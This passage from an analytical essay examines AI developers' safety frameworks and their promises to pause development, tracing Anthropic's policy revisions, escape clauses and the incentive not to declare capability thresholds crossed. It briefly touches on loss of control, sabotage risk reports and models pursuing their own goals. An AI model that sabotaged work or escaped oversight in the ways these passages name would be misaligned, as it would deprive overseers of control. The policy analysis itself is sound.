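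OpenAI does not seem to have published the rewritten framework by the end of November. Early that month, it still used the old Critical rating for a security research model that it released to a few vetted customers, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*.

### The framework written for regulators

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document that explains how the company meets its legal obligations in California and the European Union, says much less about halting development. Its top tier for cyberattacks has almost the same definition as the Critical level in the 2025 framework, but it doesn't include the requirement to halt development that accompanied that level.

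In the document it wrote for regulators, OpenAI states that a model with too much remaining risk "is not deployed" unless further measures reduce that risk. On development, it states only that a model "may be approved for continued development" if the remaining risk is acceptable. The document does not say that development must pause if the risk is unacceptable, and the wording does not strictly imply it, although most people will read it that way.

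OpenAI says the two frameworks together describe its practices, and that the older one covers cases where it goes beyond the law. A company could sensibly keep them separate to avoid penalties for falling short of an ambition, but the separation does suggest that OpenAI saw the halt as voluntary.

OpenAI has gone further in proposing rules for all developers. The Ukrainian outlet РБК-Україна's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* reports that OpenAI urged all leading developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each new capability threshold, so that careful companies would not lose out commercially. OpenAI added that it would be better to give up superintelligence than to risk losing control of humanity's future. Such a rule would imply a pause for any developer whose safeguards were not ready. But the proposal is for shared standards,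 and a company can sincerely want such a rule without having promised to follow it alone.

### Meta and the Seoul commitments

Meta, known for publishing its models' weights, stated directly in its February 2025 Frontier AI Framework that it would stop developing a model that reached the critical risk level if it could not mitigate the risk. It would not release a model that reached the high level until it had brought the risk down to moderate.

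Meta's definition of "critical" limited its commitment. A model had to *uniquely* enable someone to carry out one of the catastrophic scenarios Meta had listed. If a person could get equivalent help elsewhere, perhaps from a rival's model, the threshold might never apply. Meta also promised to secure such a model only as far as was technically feasible and commercially practicable. So Meta accepted a pause in firm words, but only for a narrow set of cases. By July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's reviewers counted Meta among the companies that had weakened or dropped such commitments.

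All four developers had also signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024. The signatories promised to set thresholds at which a risk would be intolerable, and to describe processes for continuing to develop and deploy models only if they judged that the remaining risk would stay below those thresholds. "In the extreme", they committed not to develop or deploy a model at all if mitigations could not keep the risk below the threshold.

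The last sentence is the closest the industry has come to a shared written promise to stop, and ITPro's journalist read it that way at the time. It clearly applies when safeguards cannot be made to work, but less clearly when they are late, because a company can always say it will have them soon. The promise about processes covers late safeguards better, since the risk stays above the threshold until they are in place. Under both promises, the company sets the threshold and assesses the risk itself, so it would have to stop only if its own assessment put the risk above that threshold.

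Before the next summit, in Paris, OpenAI (2025) reported on its progress and said it "remains committed to fulfilling" what it had promised. In that report, it described its framework as guiding the "safe deployment" of its most advanced models, which covers only half of what it had agreed to in Seoul.

### The promises side by side

| Developer and version | Development pause promised | Deployment pause promised | Verb used | Resumption condition | Who decides |
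|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 1.0 (2023) | Yes | Yes | "commit to pause" | Next level defined and its containment measures in place, or alarm shown to be false | A triggered test starts the pause; the board approves the policy update needed to end it |
| OpenAI, Beta (2023) | Yes, at critical | Yes, at high | "will not continue" (deployment); "only continue" if safe (development) | Safeguards bring risk down to high for development, medium for deployment | Chief executive or delegate; the board can reverse |
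| OpenAI, version 2 (2025) | Yes, at Critical | Yes, at High | "halt"; "require" | Critical standard specified, and safeguards sufficient | Leadership, after advice |
| OpenAI, framework for regulators | Unsaid | Yes | "is not deployed"; "may be approved" | Further measures make the risk acceptable | OpenAI, after advice |
| Google DeepMind, first version (2024) | As one of two options | As one of two options | "would", followed by "or" | Mitigations ready | The company |
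| Google DeepMind, 2025 versions | Left to a response plan | Yes | "only after" | Adequate safety case, for release | A corporate governance body |
| Meta (2025) | Yes, at critical | Yes, at high | "stop"; "do not release" | Risk reduced to moderate, for release | Meta's leadership |
| Seoul commitments (2024) | In the extreme | In the extreme | "commit" | Mitigations keep risk below the threshold | Each company |

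Developers were more willing to promise a pause in deployment than a pause in development. This is unsurprising, since a company loses some sales by holding back a finished product but may fall behind its competitors if it halts development.

### How outsiders scored the frameworks

The frameworks in the table come from the companies that people write about most. When METR counted across all twelve companies in December 2025, more than a year after the Seoul summit, a third had no written conditions for pausing development. The count doesn't measure how firm the other companies' commitments were, because a company can state the conditions for a halt and then write that it "may" halt when they occur.

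In the same month, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) published a more critical assessment, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They scored the twelve documents against 65 weighted criteria, which they adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power and grouped into risk identification, analysis, treatment and governance. For each of the 780 pairs of company and criterion, they published a score, the passages supporting it, their reasoning and a suggested improvement.

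Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%. These scores cover risk management as a whole, so they do not measure how far each company had committed to a pause.

Stelling and colleagues held that a developer should state how much risk it will accept, choose a measurable sign that the risk is rising, and choose a measurable level of protection that must match it. The developer should also commit that, if it can't reach that level, it will pause development or deployment until it can. They found that most companies used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for steps as serious as pausing development, and that it was unclear who had the final decision or a veto. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. This weakens even the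 firm promises, because a company that has not said what risk is too high can decide later that its safeguards are sufficient.

The scorers were not neutral. They worked at SaferAI, a non-profit that rates AI companies, and one of them, Campos, had called RSPs "risk management done wrong" in 2023. He was also lead author of the earlier paper that the benchmark came from. The scorers acknowledged that scoring involves judgement, that they checked whether a commitment was present and not how good it was, and that companies may do more or less in practice than they write down. But they published the quotations behind each score, so readers who disagree with them about what makes a good framework can still check their claim about discretionary language.

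Their conclusion is partly in line with Karnofsky's account of a forcing function. They wrote that the frameworks may be better understood as tools companies use to improve their own risk management than as a means for outsiders to hold them to account. This also fits the definition in the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, which lists protections but not a pause. If most frameworks serve this purpose, Anthropic's 2023 policy was unusual in how plainly it went further.

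Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies had made their commitments vaguer or weaker in later versions, without clear justification. They wrote that without change logs, outsiders can't easily tell whether a company has weakened its commitments or legitimately adapted them.

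## Escape clauses and the right to rewrite the promise

Anthropic could set aside its 2023 promise to pause either by invoking the policy's escape clause for emergencies or by rewriting the policy. It rewrote the policy in February 2026, having never invoked the clause.

### Clauses that open when a rival goes ahead

Escape clauses exist because careful developers might stop while careless ones carry on. In 2023, METR suggested a clause that a developer could invoke only if it believed that other developers' continued scaling posed an unacceptably high risk, and only after trying everything else, including intensive advocacy for regulation. It could then keep scaling in some scenarios, while working with governments on immediate limits that would also bind it. It would have to tell its employees, its board and state authorities that it was invoking the clause, that its scaling was no longer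 safe, and that the catastrophic risks were immediate.

Few companies would want to make that statement, so the clause discourages them from leaving the commitment. In 2026, Karnofsky wrote that he would tone the language down. He thought it was based on the assumptions that tests would clearly show when the risk became high and that policymakers would be more willing to treat AI as dangerous until proven safe.

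His own 2024 clause was much looser. It applied when someone who hadn't made the commitments came close to building more capable models, even if that rival was careful. It didn't require a developer that used it to announce anything, though he pointed readers to METR for more detailed language.

Anthropic's first policy allowed an exit only in an "extreme emergency". Its example, which GovAI quotes, was a "clearly bad actor" scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent, and where AI would help with the defence. An ordinary competitor with weak safeguards would not have qualified. In October 2024, version 2.0 replaced this with a much broader clause, under which Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent protections.

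OpenAI's 2025 framework has a similar provision with more conditions. If a rival releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. But it must first rigorously confirm that the rival has done so and judge that lowering them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Its safeguards must also remain more protective than the rival's.

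| Clause | What triggers it | What the developer must disclose |
|---|---|---|
| METR's model (2023) | Unacceptable risk from others' scaling, after other remedies have failed | To staff, board and state authorities: that it is invoking the clause and its scaling is no longer safe |
| Anthropic, version 1.0 (2023) | An extreme emergency, such as a reckless bad actor | Its case to the public as far as possible, after consulting governments |
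| Karnofsky's wording (2024) | An outsider close to building more capable models | Nothing specified |
| Anthropic, version 2.0 (2024) | A rival at or near a threshold without equivalent safeguards | The overall level of risk from AI, including its own; it must also press the US government to regulate |
| OpenAI (2025) | A rival's dangerous system without comparable safeguards | That it is making the adjustment, with information showing that its safeguards are still stronger |

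In every row, the developer decides whether the trigger has occurred. This is a serious weakness in the clauses about what a rival is about to do, because outsiders can't inspect the rival's unreleased models, and the developer usually can't either.

### A pause as long as the lead

The effect of such a clause is easy to calculate with the earlier formula. Without a clause, the pause runs from the stopping point, C − b, until the safeguards are ready at S. If the clause opens in month E, the pause ends at S or E, whichever comes first, and lasts

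max(0, min(S, E) − (C − b)) months.

In the earlier example, the stopping point was month 21 and the safeguards were ready in month 60, so the pause lasted 39 months. Suppose a rival with weak safeguards will pass the threshold in month 27, and "about to" means three months beforehand. The clause then applies from month 24, and the pause lasts 3 months. If the rival is already within three months of the threshold in month 21, there is no pause.

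Under a broad clause, a developer never has to give up more than its lead. Under version 1.0, the same rival would not have triggered the clause, and the implied pause would have stayed at 39 months. In a close race, the October 2024 change may therefore have shortened the pause more than the widely reported rewrite sixteen months later. Few people noticed, because the clause was in a footnote and the main text still included the promise not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate protection. GovAI concludes that all of Anthropic's commitments had been conditional in principle.

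### Changing the terms without touching the pause

A company can also shrink an implied pause by changing what counts as a capability (X) or a safeguard (Y). The rule "not (X and not Y)" can stay the same while X becomes harder to reach or Y easier to supply.

Version 2.0 of Anthropic's policy removed the fixed sixfold buffer. Anthropic had found that one set of its tests was not explicitly designed to establish that buffer, and wrote in its notes on the policy that its techniques could not give confident predictions of that kind. It now required an argument that a model was far enough from a threshold, and extended the interval between full evaluations from three months to six. These changes look like honest responses to immature science, but they also substituted a judgment made inside the company for a number that outsiders could check.

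In March 2025, Anthropic released version 2.1 of its policy, which no longer promised to define the next level's tests by the time the company built models at the current level. Defenders had pointed to that promise, the ASL-4 "IOU", in 2023. Anthropic explained that thresholds don't naturally come in discrete groups, and promised instead to reconsider all of them whenever it upgraded its safeguards. It did add two thresholds beyond ASL-3, with some detail on the safeguards they would require.

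Version 2.2 narrowed the ASL-3 security standard in May 2025, the same month Anthropic activated ASL-3. The standard had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, but now it excluded all sophisticated insiders and anyone a state had compromised. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) gives the reasoning in its changelog: the biological threats at this level involved large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and a jailbreak was more likely than theft to make that possible. The argument is reasonable, but the timing is awkward because outsiders can't distinguish a company that finds a requirement excessive just before it must meet it from one that couldn't meet it.

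Anthropic kept the sentence about not training or deploying dangerous models without adequate safeguards through these changes, and it still opened the company's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025).

### The default reversed

Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that sentence and the detailed safety levels for future models. It moved protection against theft by states from Anthropic's own plan to a list of recommendations for the whole industry. The company kept a few unconditional promises, chiefly to maintain its existing ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological weapons. It added the public roadmap of safety goals and a Risk Report every three to six months, covering some internal models as well as released ones.

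Anthropic's old policy started with strong safeguards and let the company weaken them if rivals lagged. Under the new policy, Anthropic starts with weaker safeguards and promises stronger ones only if rivals have them or it has a clear lead. The remaining duties to delay are in an appendix on competitors and apply to "highly capable" models, meaning roughly those that could automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams.

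| What Anthropic knows about its rivals | Versions 2.0 to 2.2 | Version 3.0, for highly capable models |
|---|---|---|
| Clear evidence that none is close | Pause until the safeguards are ready | Delay until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or the lead is gone |
| Unclear evidence | Pause until the safeguards are ready | No duty to delay |
| A rival is at the threshold without equivalent safeguards | May lower its safeguards | No duty to delay |
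| Strong evidence that all can show the risk is contained | Pause until the safeguards are ready | Delay until it matches them |

Much of the difference is in the second row. A developer rarely has clear evidence about what its competitors are training, so the default probably applies in most cases. The new duties also don't cover a model that could help with novel biological weapons but can't automate research. For such a model, Anthropic recommends industry-wide security against well-resourced attackers, and itself promises to extend ASL-3 protections to more uses.

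The default also affects how two cautious companies influence each other. If each promises to keep strong safeguards unless it sees the other without them, both start strict and stay strict because neither sees a reason to relax. If each instead promises strong safeguards once it has strong evidence that the other has them, both start lax, neither gets the evidence, and both can stay lax forever without breaking their word, even though they may want exactly the same thing as in the first case. Karnofsky seems to accept something like this, since he described the appendix as a signal of intentions and not a robust solution to the coordination problem. He was reluctant to go further because a promise to pause without evidence about rivals could force a very costly halt that nobody thought wise.

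Part of the confession METR wanted survives in Anthropic's Risk Reports. Anthropic promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they add little to the risk from other developers' models. If that comparison plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report. This procedure is better than version 2.0's, which required only an acknowledgement, and readers of the report would learn what METR wanted staff and governments to hear. But the acknowledgement no longer accompanies an exception to a rule, because going ahead is now the ordinary case.

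### What the later versions say about pausing

Five weeks later, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) added a sentence stating that the company "would strongly consider pausing" development or deployment even where the appendix did not require it. The changelog's wording was weaker, noting that the company "may consider" a pause, and it called the changes mostly clarifications. Anthropic explained that it had always been free to pause.

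That was never in doubt, because a company can stop training a model without a policy that permits it. The sentence makes clear to staff that a pause is a legitimate option, and at most it obliges the leadership to think hard about one.

Anthropic revised the policy three more times by July without changing the duties to delay. Version 3.2 let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the choice of reviewers, and version 3.3 revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July and appears to be the latest that Anthropic published in 2026, reworked the automated-research threshold. It also guaranteed access to unredacted Risk Reports to at least 200 employees, rather than to all staff with regular clearance, and the rest of those staff get a minimally redacted copy. Anthropic said it restricted access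 because some information was sensitive and the company had grown.

The roadmap has produced some checkable results. Anthropic said it was moderately confident that by January 2027 it would build an internal method for finding jailbreaks at least as good as all the participants in its bug bounty programme combined. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it finished in October 2026, nearly three months early. This supports Karnofsky's claim that a company will work towards goals with no pause attached. But Anthropic expected to reach this goal, so the result is weak evidence of how it would treat a goal that required it to stop.

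EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that Anthropic's roadmap that month also included a plan for a policy framework on the pace of AI development, because rules against deploying dangerous models might not be enough. The plan reopens the question of whether development should ever wait for safeguards, but it doesn't restore the pause.

### What had been promised

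The rewrite started an argument about what Anthropic had originally promised. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, wrote that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the RSP bound the company to the mast, as Odysseus had his crew tie him up so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. By his account, he had been asking about an apparent earlier assurance that Anthropic would not push the frontier of AI capabilities. The employees disputed that the company had promised this, but said that the RSP was an explicit commitment and that he should hold Anthropic to it. Some also told him that they were ready to pause if they could not protect their models from state-backed hackers.

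These conversations were private, but Habryka could point to a public one. In 2023 someone complained that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause. Hubinger answered that the conditions were "very clear", quoted the sentence about pausing, and called such complaints "exceedingly lazy takes".

In 2026, Hubinger replied that Habryka had misread the exchange. Hubinger said he had been correcting a claim about what the document contained, and had not claimed that Anthropic could never change it. Habryka answered that the document had always omitted the most important condition, which was whether the leadership would still think a pause was a good idea when the time came.

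Hubinger is right about the words he was answering. But people who ask when a company will pause usually want to know what it will do, and they could learn that from the text only if the company intended to keep it unchanged. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, thought critics had taken Hubinger's comment out of context. But he also wrote that much of the original text, and many employees' statements in 2023 and 2024, had made the commitments seem far more ironclad than they turned out to be. He called this poor judgement and included himself in the criticism.

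Karnofsky asked for specifics about who had promised what, and who had made important decisions because of it. He could not recall hearing such promises firsthand, and Habryka exempted him from the complaint. He also said he would never have agreed to a policy in which only the details could change, because new kinds of projects usually change a great deal. His request for specifics is fair, and Habryka's dozen conversations meet only part of it, since they show what employees said but not who relied on it. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI risk, suggested where to look for that reliance. He claimed that Anthropic and its staff had used the commitments to dismiss critics, recruit people worried about safety, and argue for voluntary measures when governments might have considered stricter ones. Thomas agreed that the policy had played some role in recruitment but disputed the point about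 regulation, which he thought the commitments had been meant to make more likely.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz collected much of this exchange in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* in April 2026. He concluded that Anthropic had broken important promises that people had relied on, and that this would make later coordination harder between companies and with governments. He also thanked the company for admitting this before the time came to keep the promise. He considered everything that remained a statement of intent, and asked Anthropic's staff to stop using the word "committed". He promised that if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at a significant cost, he would say publicly that he had been wrong.

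Surprisingly few people in the argument wanted Anthropic to keep the promise just because it had made it. Habryka thought the company should stop scaling and campaign for a pause, but that it would be strange to stop because of the RSP. He considered the old policy unworkable and thought Anthropic was right to abandon it. He still thought people should hold Anthropic to account, just as someone who sensibly backs out of a rash promise still owes something to those who relied on it.

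### Pausing, invoking the clause or dropping the promise

GovAI compared three options for Anthropic if the company could not supply the safeguards. Anthropic could keep the promise and pause, accepting that its rivals would pull ahead. It could keep the promise and invoke the escape clause. Or it could drop the promise, explain why, and add other measures. GovAI's researchers preferred the third option, although their first reaction to the rewrite had been rather negative.

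The objection to invoking the clause was that it would tempt Anthropic to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. This is a good objection, but it applies to the new policy too. Anthropic can still justify going ahead by arguing that its models add little to the risk from everyone else's, and it will still be tempted to reach that conclusion. Under the new policy, though, the company no longer needs that conclusion to avoid breaking a rule.

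A fourth option was to leave the promise in place until it came due. Karnofsky thought this would not have been obviously wrong, but he disliked the daily burden of planning for requirements he expected the company to abandon. Mowshowitz also preferred an early admission to a late one. The case for waiting is that an untested promise might still do some good, particularly if rivals or governments change their minds in the meantime. GovAI acknowledged that the pause commitment had raised the reputational stakes of releasing an inadequately protected model, and that a Risk Report admitting unacceptable risk would not cause the same reaction as a pause.

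### Whether a promise its author can amend is a promise

Critics often argue that a company that can rewrite its policy at any time has not committed itself to anything. Thomas Hobbes made a similar point in *Leviathan* (1651), writing that "he that is bound to himself only is not bound", because whoever can bind can also release.

A promise can be binding even if the party that made it has the power to rewrite it. A parliament can repeal any of its statutes, but a statute still binds people and the government until parliament repeals it. Anthropic's policy had a similar effect. With its amendment procedure included, the promise was roughly "we will not train past this point without safeguards unless we have first changed this policy, with the board's approval and in public". That ruled out crossing a threshold quietly and explaining later. Anthropic seems to have kept this part of the promise,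 since it changed the rule openly and in advance.

But most readers took the promise to mean more. When a company says it will revise a policy as it learns, people expect it to adjust tests and safeguards, and may reasonably be surprised when it removes the consequence of failing them. Hobbes's point is also weaker here than it seems, because Anthropic had called the policy a public commitment. Normally only the people who were promised something can waive the promise, but nobody had a way to ask the public, so the company released itself from the commitment.

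It is more useful to ask how much Anthropic had to lose by changing its mind. Thomas Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) explains why people sometimes benefit from giving up options. An army that burns the bridge behind it makes its threat to stand and fight believable, because it can no longer retreat. The enemy has less reason to believe the threat if the general keeps a boat hidden nearby.

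Economists call a related problem time inconsistency, in which the best plan to announce is not the best plan to carry out. In 1977, Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott gave the example of a flood plain. A government that doesn't want people to build there should announce that it will never pay for flood defences. Once people have built houses, though, it makes sense to protect them. Everyone can foresee this, so they build anyway. A promised pause has the same structure. In 2023 the promise brought trust and recruits and required little immediate sacrifice. By the time a developer reaches the threshold, it has already had those benefits, and all the losses from stopping are still ahead.

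This casts doubt on Karnofsky's hope that people would judge revisions on their merits, without assuming that loosening a commitment is bad in itself. A commitment is useful precisely when the time comes to keep it and doing so looks unwise to whoever made it. If outsiders forgive every revision that seems sensible at the time, the promise adds nothing to the company's own judgment.

### What makes a promise expensive to break

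Suppose a pause costs a company 2 a month, and breaking its promise to pause would cost it 12 in all, 10 in reputation and 2 in the trouble of changing the policy. A company that considers only these costs will keep its promise if the pause is shorter than

12 / 2 = 6 months.

The company will rewrite the policy to avoid any longer pause. It would accept the 39-month pause in the earlier example only if somebody added a penalty of at least 66 (39 × 2 − 12). These figures are invented, and a company that cares about safety for its own sake will mind a pause less than they assume. Still, the calculation suggests that an amendable promise can be of some use for short delays but almost none for the long ones that the hardest safeguards might need.

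The main pressure on Anthropic to keep its commitments was reputational, as Mowshowitz noted when he wrote that public anger at broken commitments had been the enforcement mechanism all along. It is hard to tell how much that anger hurt the company. Anthropic lost the trust of some people who had defended it, but investors seem to have minded less. Nine months after the headlines about a dropped safety pledge, the market valued Anthropic at $2 trillion on its first day of trading, according to Scripps News, though the figure later fell to about $1.3 trillion. Reputational pressure also works badly when people can dispute whether a company broke its commitment, and a broad escape clause in a footnote leaves room to dispute almost any breach. It may even punish the wrong companies, because critics can accuse a developer of breaking a commitment only if it made one.

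Procedure can slow a company's attempt to revise a commitment after its incentives have changed. Karnofsky began pushing for Anthropic's new policy in February 2025 and the change took a year, so he rejected the idea that Anthropic could revise its policy at any time. If every amendment took a year, a company that reached a threshold unexpectedly would have to pause for up to a year or openly break its rule. But Anthropic foresaw the problem and started early, and its written procedure doesn't require a year. Anthropic has to publish the new text by the day it takes effect, so outsiders may get no notice.

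Under the current policy, Anthropic needs the Long-Term Benefit Trust's approval for a Risk Report that relies heavily on comparisons with rivals, but it only has to consult the trust before changing the policy. It could therefore remove the approval requirement without the trust's consent, though the trust's role in choosing directors gives it some indirect protection. Requiring the trust's consent for amendments, or a ninety-day wait before they take effect, would make the promise harder to abandon without much hindering ordinary revisions.

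Under outside enforcement, someone other than the company decides whether it has complied, and the company can't change the terms. A law could do this, as could a contract under which the company loses a large deposit if it trains past a threshold before an independent auditor has approved its safeguards. The board and trust overseeing Anthropic's policy were exposed to the same pressures as the company's executives, and the policy didn't require them to refuse if the executives asked to change it.

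In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei wrote that the danger of losing control of a model depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold it back. The six-week training delay he announced that month was voluntary. It had a condition for resuming training, since he said that Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January, as Tahiti Infos' *Anthropic a ralenti le rythme de développement de ses nouveaux modèles d‘IA* reports. But Anthropic will judge whether its own progress is satisfactory, and it can change its mind about that more easily than it could change the RSP.

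## Whether developers declare a threshold crossed when that would force a pause

An implied pause starts only when someone declares that the "if" condition is met, and under the voluntary frameworks that person works for the developer. A company that wants to keep training can therefore do so without breaking or rewriting its promise if it concludes, perhaps sincerely, that its model has not reached the threshold.

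### How the consequence affects the finding

Suppose a company's staff think there is a probability p that their new model has crossed a threshold. Declaring this costs the company D, whether or not the declaration turns out to be right. Saying nothing about a model that really has crossed costs it H, through accidents, lawsuits and bad conscience. A company that weighs only these costs will declare when p × H is greater than D, which means when

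p > D / H.

With H set at 200 (an arbitrary figure), the same staff will reach different decisions from the same evidence, depending on what declaring the threshold crossed would require.

| What a declaration requires | D | The company declares if p is above |
|---|---|---|
| A published report | 2 | 1% |
| Extra filters on the product | 20 | 10% |
| A pause of some months | 100 | 50% |
| A pause of some years | 300 | Never |

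The company in this example can ask for more evidence as the consequence gets worse without anyone lying. It can do so through small choices, such as how many prompts testers try before they conclude that a model can't do a task. In 2024, Anthropic found that some of its evaluations had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. It disclosed this itself and thought the effect was probably small, so the episode is not a sign of bad faith. But omissions like these make a model look less capable than it is, and a company facing a pause has less reason to look for them.

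Karnofsky wrote that at Anthropic he had felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant capabilities and that safeguards were on track. Under the old policy, he thought, declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have been "extremely damaging to the company" and would have done the public little good. He did not think the company had made unreasonable calls. GovAI lists the same incentive among Anthropic's justifications for the 2026 rewrite, and adds that the incentive could have given a misleading picture of the risk.

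Karnofsky was defending a policy without the pause, so he had a motive to stress the pressure. Still, his admission is unflattering to his employer, and it is what one would expect from the arithmetic.

His remedy was to remove the consequence, because he expected staff to write more honest risk assessments if no finding could force the company to stop. US aviation offers some support for this. Until 2010, the regulator barred pilots who took antidepressants from flying, which gave depressed pilots a reason to hide their treatment or go without it. The regulator then allowed some of the drugs, under supervision. But a regulator can also keep the rule and have an independent doctor make the diagnosis. Anthropic did much less to make its assessments independent. Under version 3.0 of its policy, the chief executive and the company's Responsible Scaling Officer normally make the final decision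 on whether a risk assessment is adequate.

### The ASL-3 activation

Anthropic has acted against its commercial interest on inconclusive evidence at least once. When it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it activated its ASL-3 safeguards, although it had "not yet determined" whether the model needed them. Its policy at the time required stronger safeguards both for models that had reached a threshold and for models it had not shown to be far enough below one. Jared Kaplan told TIME that in internal tests Opus 4 had been better than earlier models at advising novices on making biological weapons. Anthropic could not rule out that the model had crossed the threshold.

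This burdened Anthropic, which had to run the classifiers and more than 100 separate security controls. A company that cared only about sales would have tried harder to argue that the model was too weak to need them.

But the declaration did not force a pause, because the safeguards were ready. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company began preparing them when its latest model was Claude Sonnet 3.7, which did not require them. This case therefore belongs in the second row of the table, not the last. Anthropic also called the step provisional and kept the right to remove the protections if Opus 4 proved to be below the threshold.

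In the same announcement, Anthropic ruled out the need for anything stronger than ASL-3, which may well have been correct. But the company was ready for ASL-3, which it had declined to rule out, and was not ready for the stronger standards. A company under pressure would have made the same decisions. The activation is good evidence that Anthropic will accept moderate burdens under uncertainty, but we can infer little from it about what the company would have done if the classifiers had been a year late.

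### A trial that could not settle the question

A randomised trial published in February 2026 helps explain why Anthropic had still not settled the question more than nine months later. In the trial, 153 novices attempted biology work in a laboratory, some with language models and others with only the internet. The success rate was 5.2% for those with language models and 6.6% for those without.

These percentages correspond to about four people in one group and five in the other, which is too few to show that the models were useless. A rough calculation shows that results like these are compatible with the models having more than halved the chance of success, and also with their having more than doubled it. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%, researchers would need around 320 people in each group, about four times as many as took part.

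The trial also tested models from mid-2025. By the time the results came out, Anthropic had moved from Opus 4 to Opus 4.6, and a sceptic could say that the newer models might have done better. Any trial that needs months of laboratory work will have this problem while models improve so quickly. The tasks were only a stand-in for the danger that the threshold describes, because nobody can ethically ask novices to make a weapon.

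The trial gives some reassurance about the models it tested, but it doesn't show that the ASL-3 activation was a false alarm. If Anthropic had promised to act only on proof of danger, it would have released Opus 4 and its immediate successors without the extra protections and still not know whether that was a mistake.

### The thresholds for AI research

Developers also set thresholds for AI that can do AI research, because such a model could make every other danger arrive sooner. Anthropic has changed these thresholds several times. Its first policy treated a model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own as a reason for ASL-3 safeguards. In October 2024, the company downgraded this to a "checkpoint" that called for more testing, because it had decided that the abilities it originally described did not need ASL-3. It also added a threshold for AI research, which it split into two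 levels in March 2025.

A model reached the lower level, AI R&D-4, if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic. The company then had to write an "affirmative case" that identified the most pressing risks from a model pursuing its own goals and explained how Anthropic had reduced them. A model reached the higher level, AI R&D-5, if it could dramatically accelerate AI progress. Karnofsky thought Anthropic could not prepare in time for this level, among others, without something like a pause.

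On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower threshold. It admitted that confidently ruling this out was becoming "increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgements than it would have liked. Part of the evidence came from surveys of its own staff. People who use a model all day are probably a better guide than any benchmark to whether it could replace a junior colleague. But they also work for the company that would bear the consequences if they said it could, and many of them own part of it. The word "fully" in the threshold also made it easier to say no, since a model that did nine-tenths of a junior researcher's job would still fall below it.

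Mowshowitz thought that with Opus 4.6 Anthropic was already deciding mostly by whether it found its own arguments reasonable. He expected that when models passed the tests for dangerous capabilities, even Anthropic would probably fall back on "vibes".

Anthropic partly made up for this by publishing a report on Opus 4.6's sabotage risk with the model's announcement. When it launched Opus 4.5, it had promised such a report for every later model that was clearly more capable. It therefore did much of what the threshold required without declaring it crossed. The main difference is that the threshold required an affirmative case explaining how Anthropic had reduced the risk to an acceptable level, whereas a risk report can reach any conclusion.

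Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed the lower threshold altogether.

| Policy version | Threshold for AI research | What crossing it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1 and 2.2, AI R&D-4 | A model could fully automate an entry-level researcher's work | An affirmative case that the risks are acceptable |
| 2.1 and 2.2, AI R&D-5 | Dramatic acceleration, such as two years of progress in one | Safeguards well beyond ASL-3, or an implied pause |
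| 3.0 | A model could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one | Work on the roadmap's safety goals; a delay only in certain situations involving rivals |
| 3.4 | Progress has doubled, or Anthropic expects it to, plausibly because of automation; or models could replace all its researchers and research engineers | Much the same as in 3.0 |

Anthropic had dropped a threshold just as crossing it was becoming hard to rule out. This relieved the company of little, because the threshold required a document that it was already largely writing. The change to the higher threshold mattered more, because crossing it no longer implied a pause, even though its definition stayed nearly the same.

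Later versions changed what counts as crossing the threshold. In April 2026, Anthropic clarified that "doubling the rate of progress" referred to AI capabilities overall, not to researchers' productivity. This makes the threshold harder to cross, because researchers who work twice as fast may still have to wait for computing power. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives the example of a developer whose combined gains from computing power and better algorithms would normally be ninefold in a year. To double that rate, the developer would need two years' gains in one, or 9 × 9 = 81-fold. The same version also makes the threshold easier to cross by counting a doubling that Anthropic only expects.

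### Anthropic's declaration in November 2026

On 5 November, METR published a review based on Anthropic's internal data and interviews with staff. METR found that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of METR's conclusions but wrote that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the research. A company can also double its pace by hiring people and buying more chips. Under the policy, it need only be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, so Anthropic does not have to prove the cause before declaring the threshold crossed.

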